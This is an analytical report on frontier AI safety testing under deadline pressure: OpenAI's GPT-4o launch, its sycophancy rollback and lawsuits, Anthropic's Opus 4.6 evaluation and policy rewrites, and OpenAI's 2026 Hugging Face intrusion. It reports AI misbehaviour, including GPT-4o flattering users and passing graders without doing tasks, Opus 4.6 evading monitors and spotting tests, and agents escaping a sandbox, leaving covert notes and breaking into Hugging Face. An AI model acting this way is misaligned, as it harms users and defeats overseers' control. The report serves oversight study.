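The party alone is weak evidence, since companies plan launch events in advance and employees expected the model to pass. Many of them were dismayed that OpenAI treated its new safety process as an afterthought. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on the dangers of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. Saunders had left in February, before the GPT-4o tests, so his account suggests that OpenAI had rushed safety work before May as well.

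Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. She added that OpenAI had held back some of the model's multimedia features to continue its safety work. A representative of the Preparedness team, who spoke anonymously, said a week had been enough to complete the tests but acknowledged that the timing had been "squeezed". "After that, we said, 'Let's not do it again,'" he said.

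He also described preparations that make the week look less reckless. In April, when he realised time would be tight, he agreed a fallback plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. Staff held dry runs and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so they could start as soon as they had the final model.

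The fallback was a good idea because it let leaders accept a bad result without missing their launch date. But it depended on the tests finding something alarming, and if a test had been inconclusive, OpenAI would presumably have launched the new version. The team also warned the Safety Advisory Group that the group would have limited time to analyse the results, so the people judging the evidence were short of time as well as those gathering it.

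### The results OpenAI published

OpenAI published the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) on 8 August, almost three months after the launch. According to the card, staff tested for catastrophic risks throughout development and made "a final sweep" before launch. The week of testing that employees described was probably this final sweep, in which case the model had also been tested earlier. OpenAI did not say how long the sweep took.

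GPT-4o's test results were far below the level that would have stopped its release. Under its framework at the time, OpenAI would not release a model that scored "high" on any risk until safeguards had lowered the score to "medium". The Safety Advisory Group rated GPT-4o borderline medium for persuasion and low for everything else. The model's political articles and chatbots were no more persuasive overall than professional writing, but they did better in three of twelve comparisons. It solved 19% of hacking challenges at high-school level, none at university level and 1% at professional level. It never succeeded in 100 trials of tasks related to copying itself and acquiring resources.

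A longer test would probably have led to the same decision, but that doesn't justify the timetable, because OpenAI's leaders chose the release date before they had the test results. Two outside groups, METR and Apollo Research, also found little cause for alarm, but they did their tests after the text version was public. OpenAI gave the voice features more time. Outside testers tried to provoke harmful behaviour in successive versions from early March until late June.

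### From months to days

OpenAI had promised more testing time, but the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the time had shrunk. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025), eight people, all OpenAI staff or outside testers, said they had been given "just days" for evaluations that normally take several months. Some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who called the change "reckless" and told the Financial Times, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less".

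The comparison with GPT-4 is rough, because part of GPT-4's six months was probably spent fixing problems that testers had found. But the extra time did matter, since TechBriefly reported that some of the model's concerning capabilities were discovered only after two months of testing. Testers of later models knew better where to look, though a newer model may have dangerous abilities that its predecessors lacked.

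The Financial Times' sources also complained that OpenAI had stopped doing some tests on its best models. The company had committed to checking whether someone could misuse a model by fine-tuning it, or training it further on specialised material, such as material about biological weapons. These tests require custom data and outside experts. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarised the newspaper's finding that OpenAI had done them only on older, less capable models. OpenAI's safety report on a newer model, o3-mini, gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for o3-mini. This complaint seems more serious than the one about time, because running other tests faster can't make up for a missing one. It also fits the behaviour of patent examiners, who cut back most on their slowest work when they had less time.

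Testers also evaluated "checkpoints", versions of a model that OpenAI was still developing. A former technical employee called this bad practice, but OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI attributed the shorter times to more efficient, automated testing. It also said that no common standard required fine-tuning tests and that it documented its methods openly.

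### Which tests can automation speed up?

OpenAI described its tests of GPT-4o in enough detail to show where this defence works. The table lists five of them.

| Test | What takes the time | Can automation shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| 172 hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each | Computing | Yes, because the attempts can run at the same time |
| Practical tasks, such as setting up a web server, that a program scores | Computing, then people checking the scores | Mostly |
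| A trial in which experts and novices answered questions about creating a biological threat, with help from the internet or the model | Recruiting people and waiting for them to finish | Only the scoring |
| A study of how far the model's voice changed the opinions of more than 3,800 people | Asking them again a week later | No, because the delay is part of the test |
| A search for new risks by more than 100 outside testers | People exploring the model | Partly |

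Automated scores need checking. In a few attempts at the practical tasks, GPT-4o passed the automated grader without completing the task. In one case it started a web server in the required form, but the server did not supply answers from an actual AI model as instructed. This kind of grading error made GPT-4o look more capable than it was, so it did no harm to safety. But an automated grader could also underrate a dangerous model, and a company in a hurry would have little incentive to look for that mistake.

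Automated testing also depends on slower work. OpenAI turned several of the outside testers' discoveries into automated tests, which it could easily repeat on every later version. A company that keeps the automated tests but stops the exploratory work will improve only at finding risks it already knows about. AI models can help search for new risks, but someone still has to decide what counts as harmful.

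OpenAI's defence is therefore good for known risks that a computer can score, but much weaker for effects on people, which may take weeks to appear, and for problems nobody has thought to test for. A company can shorten the final window for human tests by booking testers in advance, as the Preparedness team did, or by starting on earlier versions of the model. If it tests earlier versions, it needs to check that late changes have not altered the model in ways that matter.

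### The flattery update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025, about two weeks after the Financial Times report. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of being honest or helpful. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI gave a candid account of the failure a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

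The problem came from how OpenAI trained the update. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a set of signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so this signal could reward flattery. The new signal and other changes, including ones to memory and data freshness, had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check.

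Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like the update. But some of the expert testers who spend time talking to each new model were concerned about the update's tone and style, and some said that it "felt" slightly off, though none explicitly reported flattery.

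OpenAI's launch process had no test for flattery, although staff had discussed the risk for a while and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The 2024 system card for GPT-4o had already described test users who seemed to be forming a bond with the model, one of whom told it, "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought these cases looked harmless but needed more study over longer periods. Eight months later, the research on emotional reliance was still not part of the launch process.

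### Why OpenAI trusted the scores

OpenAI later said it had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and afterwards called this "the wrong call".

This framing put the burden of proof on the testers, who had to justify a delay with an impression they could not measure. Roger Boisjoly was in the same position when NASA asked him to quantify his concern about the O-rings. OpenAI's rules also favoured the scores. A model could fail the launch review on safety tests, which mostly concerned malicious users, but the company had a much less formal process for judging personality and general behaviour.

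The user trial was also weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had trained the model partly to win users' approval and then took their approval as a sign that the training had worked, so a model that flattered users would do well in both training and the trial.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that one update in ten is badly sycophantic, and that users approve of 90% of the sycophantic updates and 60% of the sound ones. User approval then raises the chance that an update is sycophantic from 10% to about 14%. Suppose too that testers feel uneasy about half of the sycophantic updates and a tenth of the sound ones, whatever users think of them. If testers feel uneasy about an update that users approve of, the chance that it is sycophantic rises to about 45%. The testers' unease, though vague, is therefore the best evidence the company has of a problem.

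The result depends on how often the testers are uneasy about sound updates. If they were uneasy about half of those too, their unease would add no information and the chance would stay at 14%. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year, so it could have checked how often its testers' doubts had proved right, but it did not report doing so.

OpenAI rationalised this warning, since it knew of the testers' unease and decided it did not justify a delay. There is less reason to blame a deadline, because OpenAI did not mention one and a longer user trial of the same kind would probably have produced more approval. Waiting would have done little harm, since users already had a working version of GPT-4o.

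### The withdrawal and the new launch rules

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and monitored how people used it over the weekend. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

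ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days exposed many people to a model that might encourage a bad decision. Two days of ordinary use also revealed a problem that the whole review had missed. OpenAI could have found it more safely through a small release, provided that it asked users what they had noticed instead of only counting their ratings.

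The company changed several of its launch rules:

- It would treat problems with behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the user trials looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy to the launch process and give more weight to the expert testers' checks.
- In some cases, volunteers would try a model and give direct feedback before its release.
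- It would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations. OpenAI had not announced the April update because it expected the changes to be subtle.

The rule on blocking launches is the most important, because it would have applied to the April decision. But OpenAI did not say how much unease would stop a release, so leaders who want to launch can still decide that the testers' doubts are too slight. The new tests for sycophancy are easier to enforce but will catch only sycophancy, so OpenAI will again depend on people noticing that something feels wrong when the next unexpected fault appears.

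### The lawsuits

Several families have since sued OpenAI, alleging that it rushed GPT-4o to market and that the model harmed their relatives. Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with GPT-4o about self-harm. His parents sued in August. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Fortune (2025) that the case would be about whether OpenAI and Sam Altman had "rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market". OpenAI expressed sympathy and said it was reviewing the complaint. OpenAI released the flattery update two weeks after Raine's death, so the update cannot have contributed to it.

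In October the parents changed their main argument from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, according to their side's *News Alert* (2025). They alleged that OpenAI had twice removed suicide-prevention safeguards to keep people using ChatGPT. OpenAI's July 2022 guidelines had told the chatbot to refuse to discuss self-harm. TIME reported that the company changed them before GPT-4o's release so that the chatbot "should not change or quit the conversation", though it was still not to encourage self-harm. The parents also claimed in the amended complaint that competition had led OpenAI to cut its safety testing short.

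Other plaintiffs make the allegation about testing more directly. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that Altman "personally overruled his safety team" and compressed months of testing into a week. The group's *J. Irwin Amended OpenAI Complaint* (2025) alleges an "intentional decision to curtail safety testing". The plaintiff, Jacob Irwin, spent 63 days in psychiatric facilities with what his lawyers call an AI-related delusional disorder.

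The Lines complaint quotes the same remark about the launch party as the Washington Post, so it does not independently confirm the newspaper's account on this point. The complaint goes further than the Post, which reported that leaders had set the date and that employees had complained, but not that Altman had personally overruled anyone. The Preparedness team's representative said that top executives had fully supported the team.

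Even if the plaintiffs prove that OpenAI cut the tests short, they may struggle to show that this caused the harm. The tests that staff squeezed into a week covered hacking, weapons, persuasion and autonomy. Another month of those tests would have revealed little about how GPT-4o might affect a suicidal teenager over hundreds of messages. OpenAI does test how its models answer questions about suicide, and more time for those tests might have helped, especially if testers had simulated long conversations. The allegation about the changed guidelines avoids this difficulty because it concerns a deliberate decision by OpenAI. The short tests may be more useful to the families as evidence of the company's priorities.

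The courts have not settled these questions. In February 2026 a California judge granted a request to coordinate 12 of the cases, including the Raines', and paused them until a trial judge took over (Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026)). OpenAI supported the request, and Adam Raine's father opposed it. By 1 December, Judge Ethan Schulman was overseeing 33 coordinated cases, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service. If it is a product, the families could win some claims by proving that its design was defective, without proving that OpenAI was careless.

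*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the separate lawsuits that eight US states filed against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. The states allege that the company moved from one release to the next with too little safety testing and used flattery to make people dependent on its models. They also cite its admissions about the Hugging Face intrusion of 2026. Their main charge is that OpenAI misled the public about how safe its products were. The length of the tests could matter more in these cases than in the families' cases, because the states might show that OpenAI's assurances were misleading without proving that a longer test would have saved someone's life.

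## Anthropic in February 2026

Anthropic itself disclosed time pressure in its testing, whereas the public learned of OpenAI's hurried tests from people who spoke to reporters. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early February 2026, it reported that staff short of time had used the model to fix the software that was testing it. On 24 February it rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and dropped a pledge not to train or release dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The rewrite also removed a threshold that Opus 4.6 had come close to and might have crossed.

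### A model that helped to test itself

In a short passage on "evaluation integrity under time pressure", Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reports that staff used the model "extensively" to debug the evaluation software, analyse results and fix problems. This software gives a model its tasks, records its actions and scores them, so a model that edits the software can affect its own scores.

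Anthropic was concerned that a misaligned model, one with goals its developers did not intend, could make itself look weaker or better behaved than it was. It judged that the risk was not significant because it thought its current training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals of its own, and because it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.

The lack of evidence is a partly circular argument, because a model that had tampered with the tests might also have hidden the evidence. Some of the evidence came from elsewhere. A British government institute ran its own tests, staff and some customers had used the model in ordinary work, and researchers had examined its internal workings. But Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 had become better at completing suspicious side tasks without alerting automated monitors. The company's argument therefore relied more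 on the model not being inclined to tamper than on it being unable to.

An honest mistake seems the more likely danger. Anthropic warned that teams in a hurry "may accept code changes they don't fully understand", and a faulty repair can lower a score by accident. But AI help also catches mistakes. When Anthropic had Claude compare results from its AI research tests across models, Claude found grading failures and noticed that Opus 4.6 had broken the rules of one task. Staff had found the same problem in the previous model, Opus 4.5, only by reading its transcripts.

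A company could keep most of this benefit by having an older model make the repairs. Anthropic already did something similar in its automated audit of the model's behaviour, which a version of Opus 4.5 conducted and scored. An older model would also make mistakes, but it would not be working on its own evaluation.

### How Anthropic ruled out the thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was still in force, and two of its thresholds mattered for Opus 4.6. A model would reach "AI R&D-4" if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". It would reach "CBRN-4" if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided that Opus 4.6 had reached neither.

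Most of the automated tests of AI research no longer helped with this decision, because Opus 4.6 did too well on them. In one test, it made a piece of code run 427 times faster. Anthropic had set the threshold at a 300-fold speedup, which it equated with 40 hours of expert work. The model used an experimental set of supporting tools that more than doubled its usual result, so better tools might bring out further abilities.

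Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 technical staff whether three months of work on the supporting tools would probably let the model replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely and two said the model could already do the job. Yet in making its decision, Anthropic counted none of the 16 answers as a yes. The result therefore depends on how the company treated the five inconvenient answers. There can be good reasons to set an answer aside, such as a misread question, but a fair check would examine the eleven convenient answers just as closely.

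The survey had other weaknesses. Anthropic had not decided in advance how many positive answers would count as crossing the threshold. It had also expanded the sample beyond the heaviest users of its models, which gave a broader view but made the results harder to compare with earlier surveys. Still, the staff gave specific reasons for their doubts, reporting that the model struggled to manage week-long tasks with the usual ambiguities and to understand the organisation's priorities, even though their median estimate was that it doubled their productivity.

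Anthropic called this decision "more tenuous than for any previous model" and said the model was in a "gray zone". Version 2.2 required the company to treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it could not show that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic did not declare the threshold crossed, but it met the two requirements that would have followed. It already had the necessary security, and it wrote a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work. The doubtful survey therefore made little practical difference, although Anthropic did not publish the report until 10 February, after the release.

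The decision on weapons had much larger consequences. Anthropic grouped its safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and Opus 4.6 had ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic expected a model that reached CBRN-4 to need ASL-4, which it had not yet defined.

In one biological trial, experts with PhD-level training used Opus 4.6 to work out a laboratory procedure, and graders counted the critical failures out of a possible 18. Anthropic had previously treated an average below 4.5 failures as an important warning sign. After further analysis and advice from experts, it lowered this threshold to 1.8, so a model had to be considerably more helpful to trigger the warning. The participants averaged 6.6 failures, too many to trigger it under either threshold.

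The trial did not allow the same time for each model, however:

| Model | Days allowed | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 2 | 8.4 |
| Opus 4.6 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Opus 4.5 | 4 | 5.6 |

The results follow the length of the trials rather than the order in which Anthropic released the models. Three results can't prove that time caused the difference, but Anthropic acknowledged that it might explain some of it. A shorter trial could make a model look safer, and a state weapons programme would have far more than four days. Anthropic conceded that it had ruled out CBRN-4 less clearly than it would have liked.

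### Outside testers had days

The UK government's AI Security Institute spent three working days testing an early version of Opus 4.6. It found no attempts by the model to sabotage safety research. When shown two conversations, the model could tell which was a test 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5. The institute warned that the model might behave differently outside tests. A US government centre had one week to test whether the model could help biology experts in ways that threatened national security.

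Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, received an early version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January and another two days later. Anthropic released the model within two weeks of 24 January. Apollo saw no egregious misbehaviour, but the model's output often included remarks that it might be in a test. Apollo therefore thought it could learn little without new experiments, which would have taken a long time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. It stated that its work was not evidence for or against the model's alignment.

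To its credit, Anthropic published that statement in full. It also called its own safety evaluation the most comprehensive it had attempted, but it released the model without waiting for the experiments that Apollo thought necessary. If Anthropic had made release conditional on outside testing, an inconclusive result would have delayed the launch.

### The old policy and the new

Since 2023, Anthropic had described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) no longer contained that commitment.

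| Clause | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger for AI research | Automating an entry-level researcher's work, then a higher threshold for dramatically faster AI progress | Only the higher threshold |
| Doubt about a threshold | Anthropic acts as though the model has crossed it | Anthropic gives its view in a Risk Report |
| Missing safeguards | Anthropic uses equally strong temporary measures, or else withdraws the model or pauses training | Anthropic explains whether the benefits justify the risk |
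| Who decides | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, who tell the board and the trust before going ahead | The same two people, who tell the board and the trust after approving the report. Both bodies must approve if reasoning about rivals plays a major role |
| Rivals | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival crosses a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones | Anthropic will delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if all its rivals have strong safeguards and it does not |
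| Reports | Separate reports on capabilities and safeguards, with public summaries | A public report on overall risk every three to six months, which also covers some models that only staff use |
| Outside review | Advice from experts, and a yearly check that Anthropic followed its procedures | The same yearly check, and a public review of the Risk Report in narrow circumstances |

The new trigger is much harder to meet. The higher threshold is two years of AI progress in one, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024. Anthropic had estimated that pace by multiplying the yearly growth in computing power (4.2 times) by the gains from better algorithms (2.8 times) and from improvements after the main training (3 times). That gives about 35 times a year, so a model would cross the threshold if progress reached roughly 1,000 times in a year. By the end of February, it no longer mattered under the policy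 whether Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher, which Anthropic had found very hard to decide at the start of the month.

Version 3.0 added a category for models that might sabotage important work, which the Risk Reports must cover. But Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, noted that Anthropic no longer promised the "affirmative case" that AI R&D-4 had required, an argument that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Anthropic also no longer committed itself to security strong enough to stop state-level thieves, and instead listed it as a recommendation for the whole industry. The company kept all its existing safeguards.

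Under version 2.2, the same two executives decided whether the model had crossed a threshold and would have had to declare any pause. Version 3.0 gives the board and the trust some power to stop a decision to go ahead by refusing to approve a Risk Report, but only when reasoning about rivals plays a major role in that decision.

### How firm was the pledge?

The old policy always had an escape clause. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, of October 2024, broadened this to any rival about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic put the clause in a footnote, and many readers took the pledge as binding. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, accepted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026),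 a blog post giving his own views, that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

Anthropic had also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, the month it first put ASL-3 safeguards into effect. From 14 May, the standard no longer required protection against employees with access to the systems that process a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anthropic explained that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not change the risk much. Karnofsky said, more practically, that some colleagues had believed the standard covered such employees, which would have been unrealistic in the time available. Both reasons may be sound, but if the aim was unrealistic in May, it would have been better to say so before the deadline was close.

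Other revisions look more like learning from experience. In 2024 Anthropic moved its full assessments from every three months to every six, because the shorter interval had led teams to test often but less thoroughly.

### Four more versions by July

Anthropic revised the policy four more times in less than five months (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, 2026). Version 3.1, dated 2 April, added that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even when no clause required it. This answers the charge that Anthropic had ruled out stopping, but it does not commit the company to stop.

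Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust its power to request outside reviews. Version 3.3, in May, rewrote the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The threshold now covers weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19, which makes it stricter, since version 3.0 had required harm "far beyond" that. But it is also looser, because the model must now be able to replace a scarce world-class specialist, when before it needed only to give significant help.

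The AI research threshold changed twice, in April and July. Also in April, Anthropic published its assessment of Mythos Preview, which it judged to be below this threshold with less confidence than for any earlier model. By version 3.4, a model would cross the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if AI progress doubled for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research.

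In the July version, Anthropic settled a difficult case, in which the rate of progress would have halved without AI tools but the tools keep it steady. The tools have then doubled the rate from what it would otherwise have been, yet nobody outside would see any acceleration. Anthropic decided that this does not cross the threshold, because it wants to detect AI progress that feeds on itself and keeps getting faster, and steady progress may stay steady. This definition of the danger is reasonable, but it is also the more convenient one for a company whose models already do much of its research.

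Version 3.4 also reduced the number of employees who can check the company's reasoning. In February, Anthropic had promised to share complete Risk Reports with all staff who have ordinary clearance. It now promises them to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a redacted version. Anthropic said it made the change because the company was growing and some of the information was highly sensitive.

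### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's 2025 framework also lets the company lower its safeguards in response to a rival, but within tighter limits than Anthropic's old footnote set. OpenAI can do so only after a rival has released a dangerous model, whereas Anthropic could have acted on a prediction. OpenAI must also stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic had set no such minimum, though it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and to press the US government to act.

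The minimum matters when several companies have such clauses. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a rival releases a dangerous model with safeguards rated 3. OpenAI may then lower its safeguards only to just above 3. Without a minimum, it could go to 2, the rival could respond by going to 1, and each would be following its own policy. Even with a minimum, the least careful company largely determines how careful the others have to be.

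Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and lower them if rivals did not match them. Under version 3.0, it starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead. The difference from OpenAI's clause is greatest when a company lacks evidence about what its rivals are doing. OpenAI would then have to keep its safeguards, while Anthropic would have no duty to strengthen its own. Anthropic expects that it will often lack enough information to tell whether its commitments about rivals apply.

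### The case against stopping alone

Anthropic's main reason for the change was that the danger to the world depends on what all AI developers do. It argued that if one careful company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The careful company would also fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

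Karnofsky also argued that protecting a model against state-level thieves might require a pause of years, while Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of crossing the relevant thresholds within two years. He thought some rivals would treat such a pause as an opportunity. It would not necessarily alarm governments either, because a company may lose the ability to show that its model is safe long before it can convince anyone else that the model is dangerous. Anthropic had been in this position with biological risks since May 2025. A company that paused at that stage might seem to be raising a false alarm, and it would have less influence than a leading company that offered to slow down together with the others.

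Whether stopping alone helps depends on how much it changes the behaviour of others. Suppose, with invented figures, that five companies each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, or about 10% in total. If one stops, that removes two percentage points, but the chance for each of the other four may rise because they move faster or lack the first company's research. The pause helps only if that rise is less than half a point each. Nobody has measured this effect, and it would vary with the length of the pause and the size of the company's lead.

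Stopping also does less good if the company that stops is unusually careful. If that company has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, stopping removes only one percentage point of risk, so a smaller reaction from the others is enough to cancel the benefit. This argument appeals to any company that believes it is the careful one, and several can believe so at once. In the race model, each team's reason to cut safety also comes from the other teams. Anthropic's old pledge applied only when it lacked adequate safeguards for its own model, which is when its claim to be the careful company would be weakest.

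The argument is much stronger against a pause of years than against a delay of weeks. A short delay gives up little of a lead and may be enough to finish a test or let outsiders read a report. OpenAI held back its Astra models in 2026 without leaving the race. Version 2.2 also allowed temporary measures, such as blocking a model's answers on a dangerous subject, so a missing safeguard did not always require a pause.

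### Does a rule that changes when it binds restrain anyone?

One reply is that a pledge to stop matters only when stopping would hurt the company. If the company can drop the pledge as that point approaches, rivals and the public have no reason to rely on it. Williams and Freund reported that some people had lost trust in Anthropic's commitments for this reason. They also worried that other companies would weaken their own policies without adding new reports, and that admitting to unacceptable danger in a Risk Report would cause less alarm than a pause.

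But the old policy did change Anthropic's behaviour. Karnofsky credited it with getting many departments to work on protections against people who try to trick the models into helping with chemical and biological weapons, and he doubted that Anthropic would have reached the same standard without it. The policy was effective while its requirements were manageable. Anthropic rewrote it before it could require something much more burdensome, so it is unclear whether it would ever have stopped the company.

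Karnofsky wrote that he had felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", because declaring that a model had crossed CBRN-4 or the higher AI research threshold could have forced Anthropic to pause. He did not think the company had made any unreasonable decisions, but his account is direct testimony, from someone who worked on the policy full time, that commercial consequences put pressure on the risk assessment. That incentive was still in place when Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 had not reached CBRN-4.

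Karnofsky concluded that the consequences had to become lighter so that the reports could be more honest. This would probably help, but an honest report may not change anything if it doesn't commit the company to act. Anthropic could instead have kept the consequences and let someone without a stake in the answer decide whether the model had crossed the threshold. Its outside reviews are a small step in this direction. Karnofsky says Anthropic delayed making them compulsory because it had little experience with them, a careless reviewer could do lasting damage, and truly independent reviewers are hard to find. Many Anthropic employees have friends at the organisations that could do the reviews, and some might donate to them.

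Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but came to see it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred that the company change its pledge openly rather than retain one it would not keep. They also opposed keeping the pledge and using the old exit clause when necessary, because this would tempt Anthropic to argue that its own models added little risk. The temptation remains because version 3.0 still allows that argument, though the board and the trust must now approve it.

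### Telling honest revision from rationalisation

Reasons for changing a rule are less suspect if they existed before the rule became inconvenient. Karnofsky had pushed for the new policy since February 2025, a year before it appeared. He had also worked on the original idea with METR, which in 2023 had proposed an exit for companies whose rivals would not slow down. This counts against the suspicion that Anthropic invented its reasons after testing Opus 4.6. It doesn't settle the matter, because one of those reasons was that the thresholds with burdensome requirements were getting close.

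A company can also apply the old standard alongside the new one. Anthropic did this when it changed the warning level in its biological trial, and readers could see that the change had not affected the result. It could do the same for AI research by continuing to report whether each new model can replace an entry-level researcher. If one could, readers would know that the old rule would have applied.

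A company that learns from experience should sometimes find that its rules were too lax. Some of Anthropic's 2026 revisions did tighten the rules, for example by widening their coverage of models that only staff use and giving the trust new powers over outside review. But the changes that tightened the rules mostly concern what Anthropic must disclose and to whom, while the changes that loosened them concern when it must stop.

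An honest revision should also leave a rule that could still work against the company's interests. Under version 3.4, Anthropic has promised to delay a highly capable model only if Anthropic has a clear lead or if all its rivals have strong safeguards that it has not matched. It has promised to keep its ASL-3 protections in any case, but Williams and Freund found it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it could not keep them. Anthropic considers a close race against less careful companies likely, and in that situation no test result obliges it to stop.

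Anthropic could fix some of this without pausing for years. It already asks outside reviewers to comment on a Risk Report within 30 days. If it promised to hold back any model in a "gray zone" until those comments were public, the rule would delay the model's release by about a month, and rivals would gain little.

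## OpenAI's missed warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion, 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability reached outside their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. More than six weeks earlier, an OpenAI team had seen models reach the internet against the company's rules. Two weeks before the intrusion, staff investigated an alert about the hacking test and advised that it could continue.

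Two accounts describe what people at OpenAI knew. OpenAI published its own on 26 August 2026, in a technical report and a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The New York Times published the other on 29 September, drawing on internal messages and interviews with employees. Only the Times article mentions release dates, and it does not tie executives' remarks about the schedule to a particular decision. OpenAI has not said that its schedule affected any decision in June or July.

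### What staff knew on each date

The hacking test, ExploitGym, requires agents, OpenAI's term for models that work through a task on their own with software tools, to find and exploit flaws in software. To measure the models' full capability, OpenAI ran the test without some of its usual safeguards and relied on an isolated environment to contain the agents. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI now sells, played a smaller part.

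From May, agents in separate runs left notes for one another in a shared store of software packages. OpenAI had not intended them to communicate, and it later called the result a message board. The table is based on OpenAI's report.

| Date in 2026 | Who had the information | How they classified it | Who could stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An unnamed internal team, which saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI does not say | OpenAI does not say |
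| 27 June | Responders to a security alert, and on-call staff | Activity from a hacking test that did not require a stop | On-call staff gave advice, but OpenAI does not say who had the final word |
| 5 July | Incident responders | A security incident in which agents had gained administrator control of the package store | Responders took the store offline |
| 7 July | Responders and their leaders, though the leaders did not know about the message board | A break-in through flaws that staff had now blocked | OpenAI does not say who approved the restart |
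| 11 to 13 July | Nobody at OpenAI knew of the intrusion | – | Nobody knew there was anything to stop |
| 19 July | Responders to a new security alert | Unusual use of credentials, which they later traced to the hacking test | Responders began stopping the test |

The responders had the practical means to shut things down, as they did on 5 and 19 July, but it is less clear whether they could have stopped a run that researchers wanted to continue. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that the rules were unclear in June. A release review would have helped little, because the danger came from the test itself. OpenAI mentions its Safety Advisory Group only as a reviewer of the investigation and the repairs.

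OpenAI disclosed these events in stages. On 21 July it admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. On 5 August its researchers told a security conference that agents had also breached OpenAI's systems weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). The researchers traced the events back to 7 May, according to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months leading up to Hugging Face* (2026). The report of 26 August covered both what staff had seen in May and the decision of 27 June.

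### The decision of 27 June

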